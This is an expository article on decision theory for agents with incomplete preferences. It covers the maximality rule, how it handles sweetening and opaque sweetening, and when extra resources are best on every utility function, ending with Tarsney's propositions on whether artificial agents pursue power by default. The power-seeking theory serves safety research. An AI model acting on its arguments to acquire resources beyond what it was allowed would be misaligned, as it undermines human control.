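# The maximality rule and when acquiring resources is best for every admissible utility function

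## Agents described by a set of utility functions

Decision theory usually describes what an agent (a person, firm or machine) wants with a single utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. Some agents have incomplete preferences, meaning that for certain pairs of options they neither prefer one to the other nor regard the two as equally good. Decision theorists describe these agents with a set of utility functions. One choice rule for such agents, the maximality rule, permits any option unless some available alternative has higher utility according to every function in the set. Money, land, energy and computing power help with many ends, but the rule requires an agent to acquire them at every opportunity only if certain conditions hold.

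### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

A town council owns an empty plot and can build a clinic, a library or a community hall on it. The possible outcomes are these three buildings and the empty plot. Suppose the council's utility function assigns 10 to the clinic, 6 to the hall, 4 to the library and 0 to the empty plot.

The outcome of a choice is rarely certain. The only builder willing to take on the clinic may have an even chance of going bankrupt and leaving the plot empty. Hiring that builder gives the council a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability, which here is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A reliable builder is certain to deliver the hall, which has utility 6, so a council that maximises expected utility builds the hall even though it prefers the clinic.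 The numbers have no meaning beyond this use, and doubling all of them or adding 100 to each changes no choice.

### Incomplete preferences

The notation p ≽ q means that an agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. An agent is indifferent between the two when p ≽ q and q ≽ p both hold. If neither holds, the two are incomparable for that agent. The completeness axiom of standard theory rules out incomparability, and an agent that violates the axiom has incomplete preferences.

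An agent has no preference between two options if it is indifferent between them or if it finds them incomparable. If one option is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, but an agent that finds the options incomparable may still have no preference. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and who has no preference about which. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so saving the father comes with counselling, which is slightly better than saving him without it. If the two rescues were exactly equal in value, the counselling would break the tie and the person should save the father. Most people would find that absurd. The same is true when the stakes are small. A person torn between bowling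 and a picnic need not choose bowling because the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, did not consider incomplete preferences a failing in the agent, and found the completeness axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Bales and colleagues add that an agent with finite time and memory cannot compare infinitely many possible outcomes, and so cannot have complete preferences. People may also violate transitivity, the axiom that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r then p ≽ r, which the theory of utility sets keeps. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study of choice under uncertainty, reports incomplete preferences and failures of transitivity in the same data.

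### The multi-utility representation

Now suppose the council values both health and learning but has not settled how much of one it would trade for the other. Two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, describe it.

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 4 |
| Clinic with a garden | 11 | 5 |
| Library | 4 | 10 |
| Hall | 6 | 6 |
| Empty plot | 0 | 0 |

The clinic with a garden is better than the plain clinic on both functions, so the council prefers it. Both clinics have higher utility than the library on u₁ but lower utility on u₂, so neither is comparable with the library. The council is not indifferent between the plain clinic and the library, so adding the garden does not make it prefer the clinic to the library.

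Any set of utility functions generates incomplete preferences in this way. More surprisingly, the reverse also holds: an agent that satisfies the remaining axioms of expected utility theory behaves as if it had such a set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the standard version of the result. Besides transitivity, and the triviality that p ≽ p, it needs two axioms. Independence requires that p ≽ q exactly when a mixture of p with some third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with that lottery. Continuity requires that weak preferences survive in the limit: if each p in a sequence is at least as good as the matching q, the limits stand in the same relation. With finitely many outcomes, preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a non-empty set U of utility functions such that

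p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U,

where u(p) is the expected utility of p under u.

The proof is geometric. With five outcomes, a lottery is a list of five probabilities, and the move from q to p is a list of five differences. By independence, whether a move is acceptable depends only on the direction of that list. The sum of acceptable moves is also acceptable, so their directions form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is the overlap of a family of half-spaces. Five numbers, one per outcome, define each half-space, and these numbers are a utility function. In the special case where preferences are complete, one half-space is enough.

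*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) considers lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. For these lotteries, the theorem still holds if the set of possible outcomes is countably infinite, but it can fail if the set is uncountable. The small examples in this subject fall well within the countable case.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) explains that Aumann instead looked for a single function that gives one outcome a higher number than another whenever the agent prefers it. (Aumann's 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* withdrew one theorem as first stated, but confirmed it for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions.) For the council, the sum u₁ + u₂ is such a function. It gives the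 clinic 14 and the hall 12, so it ranks the clinic above the hall, although the council does not rank the two buildings. The set of utility functions records this gap in the council's preferences, which a single number per outcome cannot do.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. For example, let u₃ be the average of u₁ and u₂. Any lottery at least as good as another on both u₁ and u₂ is also at least as good on u₃, so adding u₃ changes none of the council's preferences. According to Leonetti, two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection of functions through multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, forming weighted averages and taking limits. Counting functions is therefore meaningless. If three out of four functions favour the clinic, that is no argument for it, because a set with a different tally could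 represent the same preferences. One also cannot compare the size of a gain on u₁ with the size of a gain on u₂, since each function can be rescaled separately.

Much of this reasoning relies on independence, which Lederman (2023) criticizes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Suppose a coin toss decides between the clinic and the library. The toss has an expected utility of 7 on both functions, against 6 for the hall, so the council must strictly prefer the toss to the hall, even though it prefers neither the clinic nor the library to the hall. Lederman finds this unacceptable because the chooser ends up living with an outcome, not the lottery. Lederman's proposed axiom, Negative Dominance, allows a strict preference for one lottery over another only if some possible outcome of the preferred lottery is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of the other. Lederman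 also constructs a consistent theory that keeps this axiom and gives up independence. The objection is serious for comparisons that rely on mixing, but it doesn't affect comparisons between certain outcomes, which are enough for most of the arithmetic about resources.

### Unsettled preferences and unknown preferences

The same table can also describe a different situation, in which the council has one definite utility function but a journalist covering it does not know whether that function is u₁ or u₂. The set then consists of the journalist's hypotheses.

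*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models each agent as maximising the expectation of a single utility function, which is randomly generated to represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's final goals. Claims about what would be best under most possible goals belong to this kind of inquiry.

A decision rule for incomplete preferences applies only when the agent's own preferences are incomplete, not when an observer is unsure what they are. Suppose the council can choose only the clinic, the library or the hall, and cannot toss a coin to decide. If the council is divided between u₁ and u₂, the maximality rule permits the hall, since neither the clinic nor the library is better than the hall on both functions. But a council with u₁ alone builds the clinic, and a council with u₂ alone builds the library. A journalist who knows that one of these last two descriptions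 is correct can therefore be certain that the council will not build the hall. Applying the maximality rule to the journalist's two candidate functions would wrongly imply that the council may rationally build it.

Another difference is that the journalist can sensibly think u₁ 70 per cent likely, while a council with unsettled preferences cannot, because there is no hidden fact about its own utility function for the probability to describe.

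If one option is strictly better than every alternative under every utility function in the set, the divided council must choose it, and the journalist can predict that choice.

### Why an AI system might have unsettled preferences

A machine could come to have a set of utility functions by adopting the preferences of people who find some options incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an AI assistant should be built to do this. They study an assistant whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from the person's choices.

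Two of their examples match the two situations above. In one, the person has a single hidden utility function, and the assistant becomes less uncertain about it as it sees more choices. In the other, the person has two utility functions. Between options labelled 2.8 and 6.8, the person picks 6.8, because its utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 are both higher than the 7.25 and 1.79 of option 2.8. Between 6.8 and 5.2, which has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, the person keeps both, because each is better under one of the functions. More data will not show the assistant how the person ranks these two options, because the person does not rank them. The assistant still has to learn both functions and is uncertain about each.

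Common training practice hides such gaps. Developers show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and fit a single scoring function to the replies. People usually can't reply "I cannot compare these." Benavoli and colleagues model a person who chooses anyway by weighting the two utilities, with a weight that varies slightly each time. This person sometimes picks x over y and sometimes y over x, and the assistant treats the reversals as mistakes.

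If the council's weights vary around one half, it will pick the clinic over the library about half the time. A single utility function fitted to those replies gives both buildings a utility of 7 and the clinic with a garden 8. The assistant then concludes that adding the garden makes the clinic better than the library, but this does not follow, because the council finds the two buildings incomparable.

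The paper's remedy is to let people report incomparability and to give the assistant a list of payoffs, one for each utility function. One action then dominates another only if it is better across the whole list, and the assistant has no other way to compare them. The paper proves that for such an assistant, handing the decision back to a rational person is never a dominated action. This guarantee fails if people are forced to compare options they find incomparable, because they then seem error-prone, and an assistant with no uncertainty about the person's utility never finds it optimal to hand the decision back.

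This is an argument for designing assistants in a certain way, not evidence that existing systems have unsettled preferences. Training on forced choices would tend to make their preferences more settled. But the maximality rule would apply to an assistant designed this way.

### Resources and the acquire-or-decline tree

A resource is something an agent can have that enlarges or improves what it can bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation, and notes that any of them may turn out to be irrelevant or not worth what it takes to acquire. Extra land may enlarge the council's choices by making a new building possible. A better crane may raise the chance of finishing a building the council could already attempt.

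Suppose a neighbour offers the council a strip of land for nothing. The library will fit only if the council accepts. The council first decides whether to acquire the land and then decides what to build, with u₁ and u₂ in brackets:

```
                          +-- clinic   (10, 4)
            +-- decline --+
            |             +-- hall     (6, 6)
  start ----+
            |             +-- clinic   (10, 4)
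            +-- acquire --+-- hall     (6, 6)
                          +-- library  (4, 10)
```

In the tree, a clinic built after accepting the land is the same outcome as a clinic built without it. This assumes that the council doesn't care about owning the land itself. An agent that minds owning land would need different numbers on the lower branch.

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice still ahead of it, and each plan yields one lottery. At the start the council has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 plans, because a plan also covers the branch that the council will not take. The tree has only five routes, which lead to three different buildings. Tarsney also allows plans that randomise, but the council has no way to randomise in this tree.

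The option set at a point in the tree contains all the lotteries that the agent can still bring about from there by following some plan. After declining it is {clinic, hall}, and after acquiring it is {clinic, hall, library}. For one utility function, the best attainable value of an option set is the highest expected utility found in it:

| Best attainable value | After declining | After acquiring |
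|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 (clinic) | 10 (clinic) |
| u₂ | 6 (hall) | 10 (library) |

An agent with a single utility function needs only one row of this table. It chooses the branch with the higher number, or may choose either if the numbers are equal. The divided council must consider both rows. After acquiring the land, it can get the 10 in the first row only by building the clinic and the 10 in the second only by building the library.

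## The maximality rule step by step

No single building gives the council the best attainable value on both of its utility functions, so it needs a way to choose when the functions disagree. The maximality rule works by elimination:

1. List every available option.
2. Compute each option's expected utility on every function in the admissible set.
3. Delete each option that another option on the list beats on all the functions.
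4. Choose anything that remains.

Step 3 deletes an option only if a single rival beats it on every admissible utility function. This is why a council that has acquired the land may choose to build any one of the hall, the clinic and the library. The order of deletion makes no difference. If A beats B on every function and B beats C on every function, then A also beats C on every function, so C is still deleted even if B is deleted first.

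A finite list always leaves at least one survivor, because no option can beat the one that is highest on u₁. Preferences that run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, can leave no survivor. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be transitive and proposes a variant of the rule, Strong Maximality, for preferences that are not. A set of utility functions cannot generate such a circle, so the ordinary rule is enough for it.

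### A small resource added to one option

Someone can take a post at a hospital (X) or a school (Y), and has two utility functions that disagree about which is better. The hospital then offers a small signing bonus, which the person can refuse. X+ is the hospital post with the bonus.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X (hospital) | 3 | 1 |
| X+ (hospital with bonus) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Y (school) | 1 | 3 |

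X+ scores 0.2 higher than X on both functions, so the rule eliminates X. X+ scores higher than Y on u₁ (3.2 to 1) but lower on u₂ (1.2 to 3), so the rule eliminates neither, and the person may choose either one.

The hospital post with the bonus therefore rules out the same post without it, but not the school post. Philosophers call this pattern insensitivity to sweetening, and the grief counselling in the example of the two parents works the same way. No single utility function can produce this pattern, because even a small bonus would break a tie between the two posts.

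A large enough bonus would rule out the school too. If each bonus adds 0.2 on both functions, ten bring the hospital post to (5, 3), which only ties with Y on u₂. An eleventh brings it to (5.2, 3.2), and the rule deletes Y. The total bonus must exceed the school's 2-point lead on u₂, the function least favourable to the hospital. A resource can be worth having on every function and still be far too small to close that gap.

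An onlooker who sees the person take the school post and forgo the bonus should not conclude that the person is indifferent to money. (A person who met these offers one at a time could also swap X+ for Y and later Y for X, losing the bonus along the way, which is a difficulty about sequences of choices.)

### Maximal options, imprecise probabilities and Pareto efficiency

The rule takes its name from a mathematical distinction. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. X+ and Y are both maximal, but neither is optimal. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that reason can demand no more than a maximal option. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) finds the distinction in Bourbaki's mathematical treatise of 1939 and illustrates it with a man called Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy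 the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody. The other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think it through fully and still be unable to rank the two attacks. But he can still rule some things out by reasoning, since he can judge either attack less bad than the destruction of the whole of Iraq.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, also points out that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story, starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. On Sen's reading, it died because it held out for an optimal choice, when the maximality rule would have allowed it to choose either haystack and ruled out starving.

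Statisticians came to the same rule from uncertainty about facts. Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities describes a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, for cases where the evidence is too thin to single one out. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares Walley's rule with its competitors on a small example. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent, and the chooser must pick one of six bets:

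| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff at 28% | Expected payoff at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Expected payoff is linear in the probability of heads, so a bet that has a higher expected payoff than another at both ends of the range has a higher one throughout. The last two columns can therefore serve as u₁ and u₂. In both columns, bet 5 beats bet 4 and bet 1 beats bet 6, which leaves bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.

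Economists use a similar test when they compare outcomes for several people. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If u₁ and u₂ were the welfare of two people, X would be inefficient, because moving to X+ helps both. X+ and Y would both be efficient, since a move from either to the other hurts someone. Efficiency is a weak standard, because an allocation can meet it while giving one person nearly everything, and maximality is weak in the same way. The analogy does not extend to counting, since three people who gain may have a stronger claim than one who loses, but the number of functions in an admissible set doesn't matter.

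### Strict and weak dominance

Dominance without a qualifier means strict dominance, where the better option is higher on every function. If the bonus matters only on u₁, X+ is worth (3.2, 1) and X is worth (3, 1). The two tie on u₂, so X+ dominates X only weakly, meaning that it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The strict form of the maximality rule therefore permits X, while the weak form, which also deletes weakly dominated options, forbids it.

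The forms can give different results only when an option ties with a rival on at least one function. Acquiring resources easily produces such ties. Fertiliser, for example, adds nothing to a utility function that depends only on music, and one such function is enough to make refusing free fertiliser permissible on the strict form.

The weak form fits the agent's preferences better. In the multi-utility representation, an agent prefers p to q when p scores at least as high as q on every function and higher on at least one, which is weak dominance. So the strict form sometimes permits an option even though the agent prefers another available one. The strict form also depends on which set of functions represents the preferences. If we replace u₁ and u₂ with all their weighted averages that give positive weight to each, the preferences stay the same, but X+ now scores higher than X on every function,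 by 0.2 times the weight on u₁. The strict form therefore now forbids X, which it permitted before.

The weak form has its own odd result, which is that an agent can gain permissible options by becoming more decided. If the agent drops u₁, X and X+ tie on the one remaining function, so X becomes permissible again. This never happens on the strict form, since an option that loses on every function in a set also loses on every function in any subset. Troffaes counts it in favour of maximality that more definite beliefs leave fewer permissible options.

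Walley's own version deletes a bet if another has a higher expected payoff under every admissible probability (the strict rule), or if another pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some. Troffaes first removes the bets that fail the state-by-state test, then applies the strict rule to the rest. The two procedures keep the same bets whenever the list is finite.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, is firmer about ties. He thinks the only advice that deserves universal acceptance for choices without known probabilities is to avoid options that are weakly dominated across the possible states of the world. Even maximising expected utility, the standard rule, can violate this advice. If one action is worse than another only in states with probability zero, and equally good in all others, both have the same expected utility, so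 the rule permits the worse one.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Manski argues for asking no more than this because advice should help an agent do well in the choice it actually faces, whereas the usual defence of maximising a single expected utility appeals to consistency across many hypothetical choices. In Manski's example, a farmer has one field and can plant corn or soy, each of which costs 1 to grow. The corn harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the soy harvest anything from 0.5 to 1. The farmer knows only that corn will sell for between 2 and 4 and soy for between 2 and 3. Even at its lowest price, soy never makes a loss and usually makes a profit, so the farmer should not leave the field empty. Corn earns more than soy on average at some combinations of prices and less at others, so planting either is rational. Manski writes about unknown facts, but the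 argument also applies to unsettled preferences. If no alternative is better than the agent's choice on every utility function, nobody can show the agent that it has chosen wrongly by its own standards.

The rule also requires no weights, because the agent compares numbers only within each utility function, 3.2 with 3 on u₁ and 1.2 with 1 on u₂. An agent can therefore apply it without a settled exchange rate between health and learning.

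The most natural complaint about the rule concerns the same feature. If a compromise post worth (2.9, 2.9) is added to the hospital and school posts, the rule still permits the school at (1, 3), which is only 0.1 better than the compromise on u₂ and 1.9 worse on u₁. This looks perverse, but the two differences can't be compared, because u₁ and u₂ have no common unit. If someone does think the compromise is clearly better than the school, u₂ contradicts that preference and doesn't belong in the set. The rule also ignores how many functions favour an option, but that number depends on which set is used to represent the preferences.

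These answers make what the rule permits depend entirely on which utility functions are in the set. If the functions differ widely, the rule permits almost every option, and if two of them rank every pair of options in opposite orders, it rules out nothing. A defender can say that an agent with such conflicting utility functions has no basis for ruling anything out, but the rule then gives very little help to someone trying to decide what to do.

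It also doesn't help with choosing among the survivors. Sen accepts this and says that reasoning alone cannot pick one. Manski would have an adviser explain several further criteria and recommend none of them. One such criterion is to choose the option with the best worst case. Among Troffaes's bets, that is bet 5, which is worth 2.35 whatever the probability of heads. Another is to choose the option with the best best case, which is bet 2, at 2.88. Both criteria compare numbers across columns, which is valid for the bets because every column measures expected payoff in the same unit. The person choosing between the hospital and the school has no such unit, so they cannot use these criteria.

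Troffaes raises a further doubt about bet 5. Taking bet 2 with probability 20 per cent and bet 3 with probability 80 per cent gives an average of 2.40 on either heads or tails, against 2.35 for bet 5. Bet 5 survives only because this mixture is not on the list. E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible function, excludes bet 5 whether or not the mixture is listed. The objection is sound when the chooser can randomise, but then the mixture belongs on the list in step 1, and maximality also excludes bet 5. If the chooser cannot randomise, there is no better bet to switch to.

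### Opaque sweetening

Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that rationality requires choosing a maximal option when the agent knows what each option will bring. They disagree with the usual way of extending this idea to uncertain outcomes. The disagreement goes back to a puzzle called opaque sweetening, which the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010.

A fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes gets the hospital contract and which gets the school contract. The bonus goes to the contract in the right-hand envelope. Y+ is the school contract with the bonus, worth (1.2, 3.2).

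| Envelope | Heads | Tails | Expected utility (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | X (3, 1) | Y (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Right | Y+ (1.2, 3.2) | X+ (3.2, 1.2) | (2.2, 2.2) |

The right envelope has higher expected utility on both functions, so maximality requires the person to take it. Yet if the coin lands heads, the left envelope contains X and the right contains Y+, and if it lands tails, the left contains Y and the right contains X+. The person has no preference in either case. Bales and colleagues defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Under this principle, the person may take the left envelope.

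Hare found good arguments on both sides. The argument for permitting the left envelope is that the person knows that looking inside would leave them with no preference for the right one, and it seems reasonable to defer to one's better-informed self. The argument for requiring the right envelope is that the bonus is a reason to take it and there seems to be no reason to take the left. Hare also compared the puzzle with a simpler one, in which a coin puts X or Y into the only envelope and the person may take it with or without the bonus. Refusing the bonus there would be irrational, and the two choices offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities as in the original puzzle.

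Bales and colleagues reply to the argument from reasons with a case about a fire victim. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and it adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and the charity also puts a suit in each box. The victim wants casual clothes together with a suit far more than any other combination, and only the left-hand box can contain both. But each item except the dollar is equally likely to be in either box, so when the items are considered one at a time, the dollar seems to be the only difference, and it favours the worse box. They conclude that reasons attach to whole outcomes and cannot be added up item by item.

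With a single envelope, they think that taking the bonus is obviously right because the person prefers it however the coin lands, so the odds are irrelevant. With two envelopes, the odds matter. Suppose a die replaces the coin, so that the right envelope holds the hospital post with probability 1/6 and the school post otherwise. The right envelope is then worth about (1.5, 2.9) and the left about (2.7, 1.3), and maximality permits choosing either. With the numbers in the table, maximality requires the right envelope only when the chance that it holds the hospital post is between 45 and 55 per cent. A defender of expected utility can reply that this is the correct result, since at other odds the envelopes offer noticeably different mixtures of the two careers.

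The contrast between the two puzzles matters for resources. All parties agree that a resource is worth acquiring when it improves every outcome of the same gamble. They disagree when acquiring it also changes which kind of outcome occurs in which state, even if the overall probabilities stay the same.

Most later work favours the right envelope. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for judging lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The right envelope stochastically dominates the left. The test is attractive because, if the faces of the coin were swapped for the right envelope only, it would hold X+ on heads and Y+ on tails, and so be better than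 the left envelope on either face. With a fair coin, it is hard to see why it should matter which face brings which post.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for that last step in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Nobody should mind whether heads brings an apple and tails brings poison, or the reverse, and the same goes for an orange and poison. Suppose the apple, the orange and the poison are now assigned to three equally likely states, one to each. Three swaps, each between the poison and one of the fruits, can exchange the apple and the orange and return the poison to its original state. If no single swap matters, neither does the whole series, so the person should not mind which state brings the apple and which the orange. The argument assumes transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets a chooser ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome.

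They also reject deference to one's informed self as a general policy. If the hospital pays its bonus on heads under one contract and on tails under another, the person knows they will prefer one of the two contracts once informed, but they should be indifferent before the toss. If deference fails here, its defenders need to explain why it should hold when the informed self lacks a preference.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds a different fault in the state-by-state principle. Suppose a collector values each marble equally and each matchstick equally, is neutral about risk, and will not trade freely between the two goods. In one game, the collector loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In another, the collector loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. The collector should prefer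 the marble game. But the collector may be unable to compare losing two marbles with losing four matchsticks, or gaining four marbles with gaining four matchsticks. The principle then permits choosing the matchstick game, contrary to the ordinary valuation of two games that each involve only one kind of good.

Lederman still rejects sets of utility functions, which conflict with the axiom Negative Dominance. The axiom is compatible with requiring the right envelope, because X+ is better than X even though they result from different faces of the coin. But it rules out the council's preference for a coin toss between the clinic and the library over the hall. Lederman finds this preference bizarre in a chooser who may take the clinic, the library or the hall when all three are on offer.

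Francis and Gustafsson think this pattern can be sensible. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days' holiday with an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the certain job offers. Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts could reasonably prefer the certain job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's two packages. On this view, the person can judge the gamble by how it does on each thing they care about, without an overall ranking of its prizes.

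In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use this dispute to argue against incomparability itself. They prove that if some outcomes are incomparable, then under some plausible background assumptions a weak form of Negative Dominance conflicts with a weak form of the Pareto principle for lotteries. That Pareto principle ranks one lottery above another if the first gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Anyone who accepts incomparability and these assumptions must give up one of the two principles. A defender of maximality over expected utilities has already given up Negative Dominance, and so can keep the Pareto principle.

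## When extra options are never worse for any utility function

The basic result about acquiring resources holds whichever of those principles one gives up, because an agent that can still do everything it could do before has not lost its best option.

Let D be the option set after declining a resource and A the option set after acquiring it. For a utility function u, write u(D) and u(A) for the best attainable values. Then:

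If every lottery in D is also in A, then u(A) ≥ u(D) for every utility function u.

To prove this, take any u and let d be a lottery in D with the highest expected utility, which exists because the tree is finite. Then u(d) = u(D). Since d is also in A, the best lottery in A is at least as good as d, so u(A) ≥ u(D). Because u was arbitrary, this holds for every function in an admissible set, however much the functions disagree. The neighbour's free strip of land is an example, since it adds the library to the council's options and removes none.

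The result requires A to contain D, not just to have more members. A council that gives up a clinic for a choice between a hall and a library has two options instead of one, but its best attainable value on u₁ falls from 10 to 6. Containment doesn't rank these two option sets, or many other pairs. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, looked for the complete ranking whose choices differ least from those of an incomplete one. For containment, this is the ranking by number of options, which places the hall and library above the clinic even though the clinic is better on u₁.

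### What the proof assumes

First, acquiring the land must have no downside. If accepting it lowers the utility of every outcome by 1 on both functions, the clinic is worth (9, 3) afterwards and the original clinic at (10, 4) is no longer available. Non-financial downsides count too. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a larger menu takes longer to think through and may make people with smaller menus resentful, so it can be rational to prefer a short, curated list.

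Acquiring must also leave the existing options unchanged. If the extra land brings the plot under a planning rule that forbids clinics, A contains only the hall and the library, and the highest attainable value of u₁ falls to 6.

Free disposal guarantees both conditions. If an agent can discard a resource and be left exactly as if it had never had it, the agent can acquire the resource, discard it and then follow any plan it could have followed after declining it.

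Finally, the agent must make its later choice using the function in question, because it gets u(A) only if it chooses the lottery that is best on u. If the council accepts the land and builds the library, the outcome is worth 4 on u₁, whereas declining the land and building the clinic would have been worth 10. Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximising them. A council divided between two functions cannot satisfy this assumption for both at once.

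### Preference for flexibility

Economists have studied the same idea using menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it, and who consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Someone with a fixed utility function does this, because they value a menu at the utility of its best item. But Kreps also allowed the union of two menus to be strictly better than either menu alone. This can't happen with a fixed utility function, because the best item in the union is already in one of the two menus.

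Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, illustrate the difference with two people. Alice knows that she will rank x above y and y above z, so she is indifferent between all menus that contain x. Bob may turn out to have the same ranking as Alice or to rank y first, so he strictly prefers a menu of all three items to a menu of x alone.

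This version of Kreps's theorem adds one axiom: if adding certain items to a menu makes no difference, then adding them must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. People who satisfy both axioms behave as if they had a list of possible future utility functions. They value a menu by finding the highest utility it offers under each function, then combining these utilities into an overall value that rises whenever any one of them rises.

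The council's best attainable values form such a list, (10, 6) after declining and (10, 10) after acquiring, so a person of the kind Kreps described would strictly prefer to acquire. But Bob will have a single ranking by the time he chooses, so he can get the best item on it, whereas the divided council will still have both utility functions when it builds.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. A dieter, for example, may prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert because they expect to order dessert if it is on the menu. In such cases, the assumption about later choices fails.

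### Option sets in a triangle

Every lottery over three possible outcomes corresponds to a point in a triangle. Here the clinic is at the top corner, the hall at the bottom left and the library at the bottom right. Each corner is the lottery that gives its building for certain. A point on a side between two corners is a gamble between those two buildings, and a point inside the triangle gives all three some chance.

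Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and the lines for different levels of utility are parallel. As such a line moves across the triangle in the direction of higher utility, the last point it touches in an option set is a best lottery, and that lottery's expected utility is the set's best attainable value. A different utility function can change the slope of the lines or reverse the direction of higher utility.

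Tarsney's agent can randomise between plans, so the option set of a finite tree is convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points) and closed (it includes its boundary). If the council can toss coins, D is the left side of the triangle, between the clinic and the hall, and A is the whole triangle.

Tarsney then defines two ways one option set can give an agent more power than another. Under inclusion, D lies within A, and A gives strictly more power if it also contains something outside D. Under interiority, D lies within A without touching A's boundary, so A extends beyond D in every direction. The land satisfies inclusion but not interiority, because the triangle's left side is part of its boundary.

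For an example of interiority, suppose a planning authority has the final decision. The council gets the building it applies for with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. A planning lawyer offers free help, which changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. By randomising over its applications, the council alone can reach every lottery that gives each building a probability of at least 0.25. With the lawyer, it can reach every lottery that gives each building at least 0.1. In the drawing, the first set of lotteries is a small triangle inside the larger triangle of the second, and the two don't touch.

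Under u₁, the best attainable value is ½ × 10 + ¼ × 6 + ¼ × 4 = 7.5 without the lawyer and 8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 9 with the lawyer. The figures for u₂ are the same. For any utility function, the gain is 0.45 times the difference between the utility of the best building and the average utility of the three. The gain is zero only if the function assigns all three buildings the same utility.

### Tarsney's two propositions

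Tarsney's results concern an agent whose utility function is drawn at random and who breaks ties at random. The draw must meet three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability, and flat functions have probability zero.

Under Proposition 1, such an agent is at least as likely to acquire as to decline if A contains everything in D. If A also contains something outside D, the agent is more likely to acquire than to decline, though not certain to acquire.

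The proof starts with a lottery that is in A but not in D. Because D is closed and convex, a straight line separates this lottery from all of D. (With more than three outcomes, the line is a hyperplane, its higher-dimensional counterpart.) The line connects points of equal expected utility for some function u, and under u the lottery is better than everything in D by some margin δ. Changing the utility of each outcome by less than δ/2 can't close the margin, because the lottery's expected utility falls by less than δ/2 and the highest expected utility in D rises by less than δ/2. Acquiring is therefore strictly better for a whole region of utility functions, and this region has positive probability. By the basic result, declining is never better, so for every other function acquiring is either better or tied.

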